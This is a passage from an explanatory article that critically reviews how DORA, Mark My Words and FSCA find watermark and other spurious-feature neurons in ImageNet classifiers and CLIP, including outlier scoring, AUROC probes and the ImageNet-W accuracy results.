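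The size of the subsets determines how extreme the chosen photographs are. If each subset held only one photograph, the choice would be random, and if each held the entire collection, the same photograph would be chosen every time. In their main comparisons, Bykov and colleagues used 50 subsets of 200 photographs, so a typical chosen photograph is in roughly the top half per cent of the collection for that neuron.

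In the DORA paper's tests, the natural-image form matched human ideas of similarity better than the data-free form did. The lack of standardisation may be part of the reason, but the two forms also use different images, so the comparison can't separate the two causes. Missing standardisation should matter little in a layer where most neurons are close to zero on most pictures, and more where their baselines differ. An auditor needs at least some ordinary images to find out which is true of a particular layer.

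### Neurons that lie apart from the others

ResNet18's 512 neurons form 130,816 pairs, which is too many distances to read. DORA summarises them in a map and also searches them for outliers. Bykov and colleagues call the map the representation atlas. An algorithm called UMAP arranges the neurons on a flat surface, placing those with small EA distances close together where possible, so that groups of related neurons become visible. A flat map can't preserve all the distances, and the search for outliers uses the full table instead.

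The journal version's searches of real networks use the Local Outlier Factor (LOF) to find these outliers. *LOF* (Breunig, Kriegel and colleagues, 2000) explains why a single distance cut-off for the whole dataset doesn't work. Its example has a loose cluster of 400 points, a tight cluster of 100 points, and one stray point just outside the tight cluster. The stray point is closer to the tight cluster than the points in the loose cluster are to one another, so any cut-off low enough to catch it would also flag all 400 points in the loose cluster. The same problem could arise in a layer with many similar neurons for dogs and a few very different ones for household objects.

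LOF avoids this by comparing each neuron only with its nearest neighbours. Bykov and colleagues set the number of neighbours to 20. In simplified form, the calculation is:

density(p) = 1 / (average distance from p to its 20 nearest neighbours)

LOF(p) = average of density(o) / density(p) over those 20 neighbours o

A neuron that is on average 0.4 away from its neighbours has a density of 2.5. If each neighbour is on average 0.2 away from its own neighbours, their densities are 5, and the neuron's LOF is 5 / 2.5 = 2. If the neighbours were also on average 0.4 away from theirs, the LOF would be 1, because the neuron would be no more isolated than they are. Breunig and colleagues proved that points deep inside a cluster with fairly even spacing have a LOF close to 1, whether the cluster is tight or loose.

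The full definition replaces the distance from p to a neighbour o with the distance from o to its own 20th-nearest neighbour if that is larger. This evens out chance differences between points that are very close together.

The refinement also affects how LOF treats a small group of artefact detectors. Suppose that seven neurons detect the same watermark and lie only 0.1 from one another, while all the other neurons are 0.5 away from them and 0.3 from each other. Of each member's 20 nearest neighbours, six are in the group and 14 are outside it. The 20th-nearest is therefore 0.5 away, and LOF treats the six close neighbours as if they were also at that distance. Each member gets a LOF of about 1.47. A single neuron in the same position would get 1.67, so being in the group makes a neuron only slightly harder to detect.

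With 21 such neurons, the 20 nearest neighbours of each are all inside the group, so each has an LOF of exactly 1. The watermark detectors are as far from the rest of the layer as before, but none of them now counts as an outlier. Using more neighbours would catch this group but make the comparison less local.

### How many neurons DORA flags

LOF gives every neuron a score but sets no threshold for outliers. Breunig and colleagues saw this as an advantage, since in many datasets a degree of unusualness is more informative than a yes or no. Flagging neurons still requires choosing a threshold, which the machine-learning library scikit-learn controls with a setting called contamination. Bykov and colleagues set contamination to 0.01 for ResNet18, which flags the 1 per cent of neurons with the highest scores.

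The contamination setting fixes the share of neurons that DORA flags, so it doesn't measure how contaminated a layer is. At one per cent, DORA will flag five or six of the 512 neurons in ResNet18's feature-extractor layer, whether the layer has no artefact detectors or 50. The number of flagged neurons is therefore no evidence of a problem, and a network with fewer flagged neurons doesn't necessarily have fewer artefact detectors.

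The share of neurons set as outliers can greatly affect how many someone has to inspect. For CLIP's 2,048 neurons, the 2022 version set this share to 5 per cent, or about 100 neurons per detector. The journal version set it to 0.25 per cent and flagged six. Neither figure was based on an estimate of how many undesirable neurons CLIP contains, and it is hard to see how anyone could estimate that before inspecting the neurons.

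After this, an auditor has to look at the synthetic images of the flagged neurons and decide what each one seems to detect. The nearest neighbours of these neurons by EA distance are also worth checking, because if one neuron detects a watermark, others close to it may too, even if their scores were just below the threshold. If the auditor recognises the pattern, they can then stamp it onto ordinary photographs and calculate the AUROC, as Bykov and colleagues did for neuron 154. This final check needs photographs, though they need not be the ones the network was trained on, so only the search for candidates is data-free.

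### Unusual neurons and undesired ones

DORA can point to artefacts only if the neurons that detect them tend to be unusual in their layer. This is plausible for watermarks. Most ImageNet classes are animals, plants and objects, and a network trained on them needs many neurons for features such as fur, leaves and wheels. Rows of printed characters have little in common with these features. The synthetic images for character detectors should therefore excite a different set of neurons, which gives those detectors unusual response vectors.

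But a neuron can be unusual without being undesired. Of the six neurons that DORA flagged in CLIP, the one with the highest score responds mainly to white images and white backgrounds. Bykov and colleagues thought the other five seemed to detect rare but natural concepts, and could not conclude that any was undesirable. Even the white-background neuron may be harmless, depending on the task. In a medical network, a neuron that detects a rare tumour might well be the only one of its kind. It would then probably be an outlier, and removing it could be a serious mistake.

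An undesired neuron can also look ordinary. Neuron 427 in DenseNet121 responds to Latin text, but it wasn't among the ten neurons that DORA flagged at a contamination setting of 1 per cent. DORA flagged it only when Bykov and colleagues raised the setting to 3.5 per cent, which gave them 35 neurons to inspect.

Bykov and colleagues acknowledge more generally that DORA may fail if many neurons share the undesired behaviour, because the behaviour is then no longer anomalous. The 21 watermark detectors are a small example, making up about 4 per cent of a layer with 512 neurons. This weakness matters because an artefact that appears in many training images may well influence many neurons.

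Spurious features that are not artefacts are probably even harder for DORA to find. A neuron that helps to recognise wolves by detecting snow may be surrounded by neurons for ice, clouds and white fur, so its response vector would not look odd. Many of the neurons that Singla and Feizi's workers labelled spurious were of this kind. These neurons are undesirable because of the class they contribute to, but the EA distance between neurons in the feature-extractor layer ignores the weights that connect them to the classes.

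Anders and colleagues had a similar difficulty with their patched airplanes, which looked normal apart from the patch. DORA looks for unusual neurons instead of unusual pictures, which helps if a neuron responds only to the artefact. If the neuron also responds to several ordinary things, its synthetic images may show mostly those, and the neuron could escape notice in much the same way.

To find out how often the assumption holds, researchers would have to examine both the neurons that DORA flags and those it doesn't. They can do this for one artefact at a time with the stamped photographs, by calculating the AUROC for every neuron in the layer. No such test exists for artefacts that nobody has thought of, and an auditor who examines only the outliers in ResNet18 leaves more than 500 neurons unexamined.

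## What DORA found in trained networks, 2022 to 2023

An audit with DORA assumes that the EA distance is small between neurons that detect related things, and that neurons that detect something foreign stand out from their layer. Bykov and colleagues tested each assumption on neurons whose meaning they already knew, then ran DORA on four widely used networks.

### Comparing neuron distances with word distances

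Logits are well suited to testing the EA distance because each one has a class name. If the distance works, the logits for two breeds of cat should be closer to each other than to the logit for "fire engine". Bykov and colleagues calculated the distances between all 1,000 logits in each of eight ImageNet networks, or 499,500 pairs per network. They compared these distances with four measures of how far apart the class names are in meaning.

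Three of the four measures come from the WordNet hierarchy, so an average over all four mostly reflects WordNet. The shortest-path distance counts the steps l between two classes. The Leacock-Chodorow distance, as defined in an earlier version of the paper, works out to log(l + 1), so it ranks pairs in the same order as the shortest-path distance but compresses long distances. The Wu-Palmer distance depends on how specific the narrowest category containing both classes is. The fourth measure uses Word2Vec, which places words close together if they appear in similar contexts in ordinary text.

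They compared two sets of distances using the Mantel test, which calculates the correlation between them. A standard significance test would treat the 499,500 pairs as independent, although every logit appears in 999 of them. The Mantel test instead shuffles the logits' names many times and checks how often the shuffled names produce a correlation as high as the real names do.

Even a perfect method would not reach a correlation of 1, because WordNet sorts things by kind and a classifier sorts them by appearance. A shark and a killer whale look fairly similar but are far apart in WordNet. The comparison still makes sense because earlier research had found that ImageNet classes with related meanings tend to look alike. The average correlations were:

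| Distance between neurons | Needs photographs | Eight ImageNet networks | Eight CIFAR-100 networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minkowski | Yes | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| Pearson | Yes | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| Spearman | Yes | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| EA, natural images, pairwise | Yes | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| EA, natural images, layer-wise | Yes | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| EA, data-free, pairwise | No | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| EA, data-free, layer-wise | No | 0.40 | 0.40 |

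The Minkowski, Pearson and Spearman distances are standard measures. The Minkowski distance, in the form used here, adds up the differences between two neurons' activations over many photographs. The Pearson and Spearman distances are small when the two neurons' activations rise and fall together. CIFAR-100 is a set of small photographs in 100 classes.

Bykov and colleagues describe the data-free distance as on par with measures that need photographs. This is roughly fair for the three standard measures on ImageNet, although Pearson scored higher on six of the eight networks. On CIFAR-100, the data-free distance scored lower than all three. In an earlier version of the paper, they also repeated the calculation with random noise in place of the synthetic images. The correlations fell to about zero, so the procedure doesn't produce agreement by itself.

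A correlation of 0.40 means the word distances account for about 16 per cent of the variation in the EA distances. Related logits are therefore closer on average, but any single distance could easily be misleading. The correlation also varied between networks, from 0.53 for ViT to 0.16 for ShuffleNetV2, where every other measure also did badly.

The test covers only logits, each of which is trained to represent one named class. An auditor would use DORA mainly on neurons in the feature-extractor layer, which have no such target. Nobody has a list of their true meanings to compare the distances with, so it is unclear how well the result applies to these neurons.

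### Ten digits among 200 classes of photographs

Bykov and colleagues tested whether foreign concepts stand out by deliberately adding some to a network's training data. They trained a ResNet18 on 200 classes of photographs from Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, and on the ten handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. The trained network had 210 logits, and a good outlier search should rank the ten digit logits above the other 200.

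They tried five outlier detectors, including LOF. Feature bagging runs a detector repeatedly on random parts of the data and combines the scores. Isolation forest divides the data at random and counts how few cuts it takes to separate a point from the others. A one-class support vector machine (SVM) draws a boundary around most of the points. The angle-based detector looks at the directions from one point to all the others, which vary little if the point lies far outside the crowd. For each detector, the AUROC is the probability that a random digit logit gets a higher outlier score than a random photograph logit. Some detectors involve chance, so the figures are averages over 100 runs:

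| Outlier detector | Pearson | EA, natural images, layer-wise | EA, data-free, pairwise | EA, data-free, layer-wise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angle-based | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| Feature bagging | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| Isolation forest | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.61 |
| LOF | 0.53 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| One-class SVM | 1.00 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| Mean | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.76 |

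The pairwise form did better than the layer-wise form with every detector, the reverse of the result in the word comparison. With LOF, the pairwise form separated the digits perfectly and the layer-wise form scored 0.87, but Bykov and colleagues still used the layer-wise form with LOF for the real networks. The choice of detector mattered at least as much as the choice of distance. For example, Pearson scored 1.00 with the one-class SVM and close to chance with LOF.

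An AUROC of 0.87 may also be less useful in an audit than it sounds, because it means that on average 26 of the 200 photograph logits outranked each digit logit. With contamination at 1 per cent, LOF would flag only two or three of the 210 logits, and these might include no digit logits, depending on how the scores are spread.

Digits are also an easy case. Every MNIST picture shows a white shape on a black background, so almost any feature distinguishes it from a photograph. The ten digits also had their own classes, so training rewarded the network for giving each a dedicated logit. A watermark usually lies on top of an ordinary photograph and has no class, so a neuron that responds to it may also respond to parts of the photograph. DORA's success on the digits is therefore little guide to how often it would find a watermark neuron, although a failure would have been strong evidence against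 it.

An earlier version of the paper reported a test that is closer to a real audit in one respect, because it used the feature-extractor layer of an ImageNet ResNet18. The researchers added 25 artificial neurons to the 512 real ones, each a random weighted sum of neurons from one stage of the network. With the layer-wise distance and LOF, the AUROC for detecting the artificial neurons was between 0.63 and 0.78, depending on the stage. The pairwise distance did better for three of the five stages, with a perfect score for the last. Bykov and colleagues wrote that all the detectors performed well, which overstates results like 0.63. But a random sum of neurons isn't much like a watermark detector, so a low score here would not rule out success with watermarks.

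### Chinese characters in ResNet18

Bykov and colleagues then ran DORA on the feature-extractor layer of the standard ImageNet ResNet18. They report that DORA found five outliers but list six: neurons 7, 99, 154, 160, 162 and 393. They recognised a pattern only in the synthetic images for neuron 154, which contained the strokes resembling Chinese characters.

They confirmed it with the 998 stamped photographs, on which it scored 0.94. These photographs came from a public sample of ImageNet. They had removed two pictures from the sample, in the classes "carton" and "terrapin", because those already had watermarks.

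The stamps were large: the pictures are 224 pixels wide and the characters have a font size of 30. If each character is about 30 pixels wide, a line of seven takes up about 210 pixels, nearly the full width. The probe didn't vary the stamp size, and a neuron that responds to large stamps might miss a small logo in a corner. But the neuron does seem to respond to more than artificial stamps, since some of the training photographs that activate it most contain real watermarks.

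They also ran the probe on the other neurons in the layer, which makes it more informative. Neuron 154 had the highest AUROC of all 512, and its nearest neighbours by EA distance came next. They singled out six of these neighbours, neurons 81, 129, 282, 347, 439 and 489, which have similar synthetic images. Neurons closer to this group on the representation atlas were generally better at detecting the characters. This is probably the paper's best evidence that EA distance is meaningful for neurons without labels, because it was calculated without the stamped photographs.

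DORA flagged only one of the seven character detectors in the group, neuron 154. The researchers found the other six by examining the neurons near it. DORA missed the others partly because the contamination setting allowed only six flags in the whole layer.

To see which classes the group might affect, Bykov and colleagues fed its synthetic images through the full network. The most common predictions were "carton", "swab", "apron", "monitor" and "broom". They also generated synthetic images for logits from this list and saw character-like patterns in them too. This shows a path from the character detectors to particular classes, which a single neuron's AUROC can't show.

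Synthetic images are extreme and contain more than characters, so even if a network classifies one as "apron", a watermark on a normal photograph might not make it predict "apron". Testing that requires adding watermarks to photographs and recording how the class scores change, as *Mark My Words* did for twenty networks.

### MobileNetV2 and DenseNet121

Bykov and colleagues found character detectors in ResNet18 and two other ImageNet networks, so the detectors are less likely to be a quirk of one training run.

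DORA flagged 13 of the 1,280 neurons in the examined layer of MobileNetV2. The synthetic images for four of these, neurons 397, 484, 806 and 1131, contained patterns typical of Chinese characters. Tests with the stamped photographs revealed a distinct group of sensitive neurons in one corner of the atlas. According to the text, the neighbours of all four belong to this group, but according to a figure caption, only three flagged neurons are inside it. In either case, this was DORA's best result, as nearly a third of the flagged neurons led to the artefact.

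DORA flagged ten of the 1,024 neurons in DenseNet121's feature-extractor layer. One of them, neuron 768, turned out to detect Chinese characters. The five neurons closest to it had similar synthetic images and also did well on the stamped photographs.

The DenseNet121 search also identified neuron 427 as a detector of Latin text. To test it, the researchers made a second set of photographs stamped with random letters of the English alphabet, and the neuron scored 0.84. Its neighbours 463, 507 and 733 also responded to Latin text. The ImageNet photographs that most activated neurons 427 and 768 supported the labels given to both.

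DORA flagged neuron 427 only at the looser contamination setting of 3.5 per cent. An auditor who stopped at the first ten neurons would have had no sign that they had missed a text detector. They also couldn't rely on 3.5 per cent for the next audit, because the right setting depends on how unusual the next artefact is.

Whether neuron 427 is undesired is also a matter of judgement, because Latin text is a reasonable cue for some classes, such as "book jacket". Bykov and colleagues treat text detectors as artefacts because ImageNet has no class for watermarks, but that argument is stronger for Chinese characters than for Latin letters.

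### CLIP

The search of the CLIP network was the most realistic test of a data-free method, because CLIP's training images are secret, but it was also the least successful. Bykov and colleagues generated three synthetic images for each of 2,048 neurons in the last convolutional layer of CLIP ResNet50, with 512 optimisation steps per image, and set the contamination parameter so that DORA flagged six neurons.

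Neuron 1865 is the white-background detector with the highest outlier score. Its synthetic images and the ImageNet photographs that most activate it both support this label. The neuron is very different from those that detect animals or places, so the outlier score was right in that sense. A white background could mislead a classifier, for example if most photographs of laptops in a shop's catalogue have one. But the researchers didn't test whether CLIP's answers depend on the neuron.

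The other five neurons (631, 658, 838, 1666 and 1896) represent rare but natural concepts, which is plausible for a network trained on a very broad collection of images. Broader training data should produce more neurons that are unusual but legitimate, which makes a high outlier score weaker evidence of an artefact.

The researchers learned more from browsing the atlas by hand. They found groups of neurons for reptiles, fish, money and Asian countries, with neurons for India, China and Japan close to one another. They also found the five neurons with the clearest potential for harm, 95, 255, 996, 1502 and 2011, which respond to explicit or pornographic images. Many developers would want to know about these before building a product on CLIP, though the neurons would be useful to someone building a content filter. None of the five was among the six outliers, and the researchers found them only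 because someone looked at the groups and recognised the content.

### How many of the flags led to an artefact

The results for the four networks at the original settings, before the change for DenseNet121, were:

| Network | Neurons in the layer | Flagged | Flagged neurons that detect characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 512 | 6 | 1 |
| MobileNetV2 | 1,280 | 13 | 4 |
| DenseNet121 | 1,024 | 10 | 1 |
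| CLIP ResNet50 | 2,048 | 6 | 0 |
| Total | 4,864 | 35 | 6 |

About one in six flagged neurons detected characters. The abstract of Bykov and colleagues' published paper says that outliers "often correspond to undesired and spurious concepts", which holds only in a loose sense of "often". Flagging outliers would still save an auditor a lot of work. In the three ImageNet networks, an auditor would have had to look at 29 of 2,816 neurons to find at least one character detector in each network.

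DORA very likely did better than chance. The seven detectors singled out in ResNet18 are 1.4 per cent of its layer. If detectors were equally common in all three ImageNet networks, 29 random neurons would contain 0.4 of them on average, whereas DORA flagged six. The true share is probably higher, because other neurons near the group also responded to the characters, but even at 5 per cent one would expect only one or two. The evidence is weaker than six separate successes would be, because the four detectors in MobileNetV2 lie close together, and such neurons tend to be outliers together.

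People recognised and confirmed six of the 35 flagged neurons as artefact detectors, but the share that detects some artefact could be higher. Bykov and colleagues followed up the neurons whose synthetic images looked like writing, and their probes tested only for writing. Among the other 29, neurons 7, 99, 160, 162 and 393 in ResNet18 might detect something rare but harmless, or an artefact that nobody recognised.

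Recognition was easier here because Anders and colleagues had already reported Chinese watermarks in the "carton" class in 2019. Starting with a known artefact was sensible because the researchers could check the result. Someone who had never heard of the watermarks might still have noticed the strokes in the synthetic images, but the experiments don't test whether DORA can lead people to an artefact they don't already suspect.

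The number of artefact detectors that DORA misses is harder to judge. The researchers had probe scores for the whole layer in ResNet18, so they could have counted the neurons above some AUROC, such as 0.8, and reported how many of these DORA had flagged. They gave no such figure for any network. The closest evidence is from ResNet18, where DORA flagged only one of the seven character detectors, though it was the most sensitive of them.

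The researchers also did not vary how many neurons share an artefact. They concede that a widespread artefact would no longer look anomalous, but no experiment shows how widespread it has to be before DORA stops finding it. An earlier version of the digit test came close to testing this. It used 47 handwritten letters and digits instead of ten digits, and these formed a block in the table of distances that a person could see at once. LOF with 20 neighbours might well have missed a group that large, but the researchers reported no detection scores for that version.

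### Character detectors after training on X-rays

A few character detectors in an ImageNet network could cause harm even if nobody uses the network to recognise cartons, because transfer learning with fixed weights passes them on unchanged. The detectors might disappear if developers instead fine-tune the network, which means continuing to train all its weights on the new task.

Bykov and colleagues tested this with DenseNet121 and CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays with 224,316 training examples labelled for several findings. They fine-tuned the network on the X-rays, reduced to 256 pixels wide. It learned the task reasonably well, reaching an AUROC of 0.88 for the medical labels on the validation images.

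The text detectors remained after fine-tuning on X-rays. Neuron 427 scored 0.84 for Latin text before fine-tuning and 0.81 afterwards. Neuron 768 still detected Chinese characters, and DORA still identified both neurons as outliers. This may be because fine-tuning changes a neuron only as far as doing so reduces errors on the new images, so a neuron with little effect on the answers for X-rays would change little. The experiment covers one network and apparently one training run, so it isn't clear whether the small drop in neuron 427's score is meaningful.

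Neuron 427's survival matters more than neuron 768's because X-rays often contain Latin letters, for instance to mark the left or right side of the body. If one hospital used a certain marker and also treated more severe cases, a network could learn to associate the marker with disease, and a neuron that already detects letters would make that association easier to learn.

Bykov and colleagues measured neuron 427's response to letters on ordinary ImageNet photographs, not on X-rays, and did not report whether letters changed any diagnosis. The fine-tuned network's last layer might give the neuron almost no weight for any disease. A hospital could test whether letters affect the diagnoses by adding letters to X-rays that have none and comparing the results.

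## Watermark sensitivity across twenty ImageNet networks, 2023

DORA had found character detectors in three ImageNet networks, and in one network the detectors remained after training on X-rays. The next question was how common such neurons are in the networks that people download and reuse. Researchers already know the artefact, so instead of searching for outliers they can stamp it onto photographs and measure how every neuron responds.

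In *Mark My Words*, released in March 2023, Bykov and colleagues tested 20 ImageNet networks for sensitivity to watermarks. The networks ranged from AlexNet, an early convolutional network, to ViT and BEiT, which divide a picture into patches instead of sliding filters across it. They reused the stamping test from the DORA experiments and added three sets of photographs, with Latin letters, Hindi characters and digits in place of the Chinese characters. They calculated the AUROC of every logit and of the neurons in each network's feature-extractor layer.

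### Neurons that a mark suppresses

They scored each neuron by

d = max(A, 1 − A)

where A is its AUROC. If a logit has an AUROC of 0.05, the marked picture gets the lower value in 95 per cent of pairs, so d is 0.95. Ranking neurons by plain AUROC would put this logit at the very bottom, below one that ignores the mark and scores 0.5. But both kinds of sensitivity can cause errors. A mark that raises the "carton" logit can make the network call a broom a carton, and a mark that lowers the "broom" logit can have the same result.

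Some ImageNet logits reliably fall when an image contains Chinese characters. Bykov and colleagues believed they were the first to report this, and they didn't find a comparable effect for the other scripts. Training on watermarked pictures of cartons could explain the drop, since each such picture pushes the "carton" logit up and competing logits down.

The measure d doesn't show the direction of the effect. It also can't fall below 0.5, so random variation biases it upwards, but with this many photographs the bias is small. Two unrelated sets of 998 photographs would rarely give an AUROC more than 0.04 away from 0.5.

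### More classes than "carton"

Researchers had previously linked the Chinese watermarks mainly to "carton". Bykov and colleagues averaged each class's AUROC over the 20 networks and found that "monitor", "broom", "apron" and "safe" were sensitive to them too. Three of these four had appeared in the DORA study, but only as predictions for synthetic images, so the stamped photographs are better evidence that the characters affect these classes.

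Nearly all the networks had sensitive logits, and GoogLeNet had the most, with 285 out of 1,000. The text of the paper gives no cut-off for what counts as sensitive, and the total depends heavily on it. Bykov, Kopf and Höhne later used a similar test in *Finding Spurious Correlations with Function-Semantic Contrast Analysis* (2023), but counted only logits with an AUROC above 0.9, and found 21 in GoogLeNet and 22 in DenseNet-161. The stricter count leaves out suppressed logits as well as weakly sensitive ones, so the two GoogLeNet totals don't contradict each other, but 21 is a better guide to how many classes have logits that the characters strongly raise.

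Neither count measures how many labels would change. A logit can rise on every marked picture and still stay far below the highest one. If the characters raised all 1,000 logits by the same amount, every logit might look sensitive, but the softmax probabilities would not change.

A significant proportion of neurons in the feature-extractor layers were highly sensitive to the characters. Several networks, including ResNet-18, GoogLeNet and DenseNet-161, had at least a few neurons with d above 0.95. This is slightly surprising for ResNet-18, because the highest AUROC in that layer in the DORA study was 0.94, for neuron 154. The higher-scoring neurons may be ones that the characters suppress, or the new random stamps may have shifted the scores slightly.

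### What the other scripts rule out

Stamping Chinese characters on photographs produced clearly higher average scores for the most sensitive classes than stamping Latin letters, Hindi characters or digits. Every stamp covers part of the photograph and adds sharp edges, so those changes alone don't explain the difference. Since the other scripts also mostly affected classes such as "web site", Bykov and colleagues concluded that the response to Chinese characters is a Clever Hans effect, but did not extend this conclusion to other text.

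The comparison does not show which property of the characters a neuron responds to. Chinese characters often have many strokes in a square space, so they can look much denser than Latin letters at the same font size. A neuron that responds to dense, blocky strokes would therefore pass the test as a detector of Chinese.

Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, provide some evidence on this. They had put a watermark on ImageNet's validation photographs to measure its effect on accuracy, and in an appendix they varied what it said. The results for ResNet-50, in percentage points, were:

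| Watermark | Change in overall accuracy | Change in accuracy on "carton" |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese, "shortcut" three times | −26.6 | +40 |
| Chinese, the numbers one to six | −6.1 | +22 |
| Korean, "shortcut" twice | −12.3 | +34 |
| Japanese, "shortcut" | −2.7 | +18 |
| English, "shortcut" | −6.4 | +8 |
| English, the letters a to l | −5.5 | +4 |
| Arabic, "shortcut" | −7.8 | +4 |

The Chinese numerals have simple shapes (the character for "one" is a single horizontal line), and they lowered overall accuracy no more than an English word did. Korean writing lowered it twice as much. Chinese script alone therefore does not explain the large loss in the first row. Li and colleagues suspect that complex shapes matter because they look more like the watermarks in the training photographs.

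The results in the last column match the watermark's writing system more closely. All the East Asian watermarks raised accuracy on "carton" by at least 18 points, and none of the others raised it by more than 8. The validation set has only 50 photographs of cartons, so each photograph accounts for 2 points. The gap between the groups is probably real, but smaller differences in this column mean little.

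"Chinese-character detector" is thus a convenient but possibly inexact label, since these neurons may respond to Korean writing and ignore a row of simple Chinese numerals. This is only an inference from the network's outputs, because nobody tested the individual neurons on these watermarks.

### The effect on accuracy

The watermark in the first row is the one Li and colleagues used for their main test set, ImageNet-W. They wrote it in half-transparent white across the middle of every validation photograph. The font size is 36 on a picture 224 pixels wide, so the six characters span nearly the full width.

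The papers by Bykov and colleagues quote two different figures from this work. *Mark My Words* gives an average drop in performance of 10.6 per cent, while the later paper gives a drop of up to 26.7 per cent. Both describe the loss of accuracy over all 1,000 classes, in percentage points, but for different sets of models:

- The average is 10.7 points in the final version of the paper by Li and colleagues, and covers the models in their main comparison. It depends on which models one includes, and for the longer list of 32 models in their appendix it works out at about 9.
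- The drop of 26.7 points is the worst case, an ordinary ResNet-50, whose accuracy fell from 76.1 to 49.4 per cent. In relative terms, it lost about 35 per cent of its accuracy.

The paper also gives 26.7 points as the average gain in accuracy on the "carton" class that the watermark caused across the models in the main comparison. This figure is easy to confuse with ResNet-50's loss of accuracy over all classes, but the two are related only in that the same watermark caused both.

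The gain on "carton" shows that ResNet-50 had learned to rely on the watermark. According to Li and colleagues, many of the carton photographs in the training set have a watermark, but none of those in the validation set do. The network recognised only 48 per cent of the validation cartons, well below its overall accuracy. The ordinary test results would have shown that the class was weak, but not that the missing watermark was a reason.

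Most of ResNet-50's errors on ImageNet-W probably didn't come from predicting "carton". The watermark raised the average probability the network gave this class by 7.6 points, less than a third of the loss in accuracy. The comparison is rough because probabilities aren't final labels, but it fits the finding that the characters affect many other classes. Part of the loss also isn't specific to Chinese watermarks, since English letters lowered the network's accuracy by about 6 points.

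Larger models and models with more training data generally did better. The biggest models in the main comparison lost between 3.1 and 4.9 points, which is less than ResNet-50 lost with English letters. CLIP can classify ImageNet photographs without training on ImageNet labels, by matching each picture with the class names. The watermark still raised the accuracy of three versions of CLIP on "carton" by 12 to 16 points, or six to eight photographs.

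Li and colleagues found similar watermarks on carton pictures in LAION, a public collection of web images on which two of these versions were trained. They suspect the marks, which give carton factories' names or contacts, come from the way cartons appear on the web. If so, collecting more web images won't necessarily remove the association. But the effect on CLIP was small. When they repeated the test on ImageNetV2, a newer set with only ten carton photographs, two of the three versions showed no gain in accuracy on "carton".

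Researchers still use this kind of watermark as a test. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that alter a network's internal representation of an image, adapts it to ten ImageNet classes and measures the drop in accuracy from clean to watermarked pictures. Because the researchers add a watermark for each class during training, the benchmark measures how methods handle a planted artefact and doesn't show how often newer networks learn one from ordinary data.

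### Leaving the sensitive neurons out

*Mark My Words* also proposes a remedy for transfer learning. If a developer is going to train a new last layer anyway, they can simply withhold the most watermark-sensitive neurons from it. The other neurons don't change, and the new classes can't depend on those that are missing. (Later audits switch neurons off in networks that are already in use.)

Bykov and colleagues tried this with DenseNet-161 and Caltech-256, a collection of photographs in 256 classes. They ranked the roughly 2,200 neurons in DenseNet-161's feature-extractor layer by d for Chinese characters, left out a share of the highest-ranked ones, and trained a new last layer on the rest. They did this for ten shares between 0 and 50 per cent, each time measuring accuracy on Caltech-256 and the sensitivity of the 256 new logits to the characters.

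Leaving out 0.5 per cent of the neurons, about 11, significantly reduced the new logits' sensitivity. Leaving out up to 10 per cent, about 220, reduced the sensitivity further without significantly affecting accuracy. The new logits' AUROC scores also moved closer together, with fewer extremes in either direction.

This remedy takes little work, and the result at 0.5 per cent suggests that a handful of neurons accounted for much of the sensitivity. But removing the best detectors doesn't remove all the information about watermarks. Suppose 25 of the remaining neurons each have an AUROC of only 0.6 for the characters, but otherwise vary independently and have activations that follow a bell curve. The sum of their activations then has an AUROC of about 0.90. A last layer could form such a sum if watermarks happened to be useful in the new training data, and ranking neurons individually would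 not reveal this risk.

The experiment also covers only one network and one new task. The researchers did not report what happened when they left out the same number of randomly chosen neurons, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from choosing the sensitive ones. They tested how the logits responded to watermarks but did not report how many watermarked Caltech-256 pictures the classifier got wrong.

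Li and colleagues kept all the neurons and retrained ResNet-50's last layer on ImageNet photographs with random Chinese, Japanese and Korean characters added, so that characters no longer indicated any particular class. The drop in accuracy on ImageNet-W shrank from 25.4 to 5.8 points, while accuracy on clean photographs stayed at about 76.3 per cent. The remaining drop is about the same as the drop that English letters caused in the original network, so much of it may come from covering part of the picture. This experiment provides stronger evidence than the Caltech-256 experiment because it measures the classifier's answers.

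They mainly warn that a remedy for one shortcut can make another worse, so they compare the problem to Whac-A-Mole. For example, they tested EIIL, which tries to work out from a partly trained network which pictures contain a shortcut. It increased the loss on ImageNet-W to 33.5 points. Adding random characters also increased the network's reliance on backgrounds by 0.15 points, though this could easily be noise. Bykov and colleagues did not check whether leaving out neurons had such side effects.

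### Comparing what classes mean with how logits respond

All of these tests begin with a known watermark. Bykov and colleagues designed Function-Semantic Contrast Analysis (FSCA) to find spurious features that nobody has identified in advance. It looks for pairs of classes that have dissimilar meanings but whose logits respond to the same images. A hidden factor in the training data, such as a watermark in both classes, could cause this.

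FSCA measures how similarly two logits respond with the EA distance, in its pairwise form and with ten photographs per logit, each the strongest of 5,000. It measures the difference in meaning with the Wu-Palmer distance in WordNet:

distance = 1 − 2s / (a + b)

Here a and b are the numbers of steps from the top of the hierarchy down to the two classes, and s is the number of steps down to the narrowest category that contains both.

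The two distances have different scales, so FSCA converts each into a percentile among all pairs of classes. The contrast score is

score = percentile of semantic distance − percentile of EA distance

It runs from −1 to 1, and is high for classes that are far apart in meaning but close together in the network.

"Diaper" and "rocking chair" are such a pair. Suppose, using invented depths, that they are 8 and 9 steps down the hierarchy and their narrowest shared category is 5 steps down. Their semantic distance is then 1 − (2 × 5)/(8 + 9), or about 0.41. If 36 per cent of all pairs have a smaller semantic distance and 1 per cent have a smaller EA distance, the contrast score is 0.36 − 0.01 = 0.35.

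The real score for this pair in DenseNet-161 was also 0.35. Two classes can score this high without having wildly different meanings. The researchers considered only the 1 per cent of pairs with the smallest EA distances, so the semantic percentile was at most about 0.36, which means that nearly two-thirds of all pairs are further apart in meaning than diapers and rocking chairs.

The photographs that most raised each of the two logits showed young children, which explained the connection. ImageNet has no class for children, but many of its rocking-chair pictures include a child. When the researchers pasted a child onto pictures of chairs, the network's prediction shifted towards "rocking chair", though they illustrated this with only a few pictures.

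### What people found in the top 1,000 pairs

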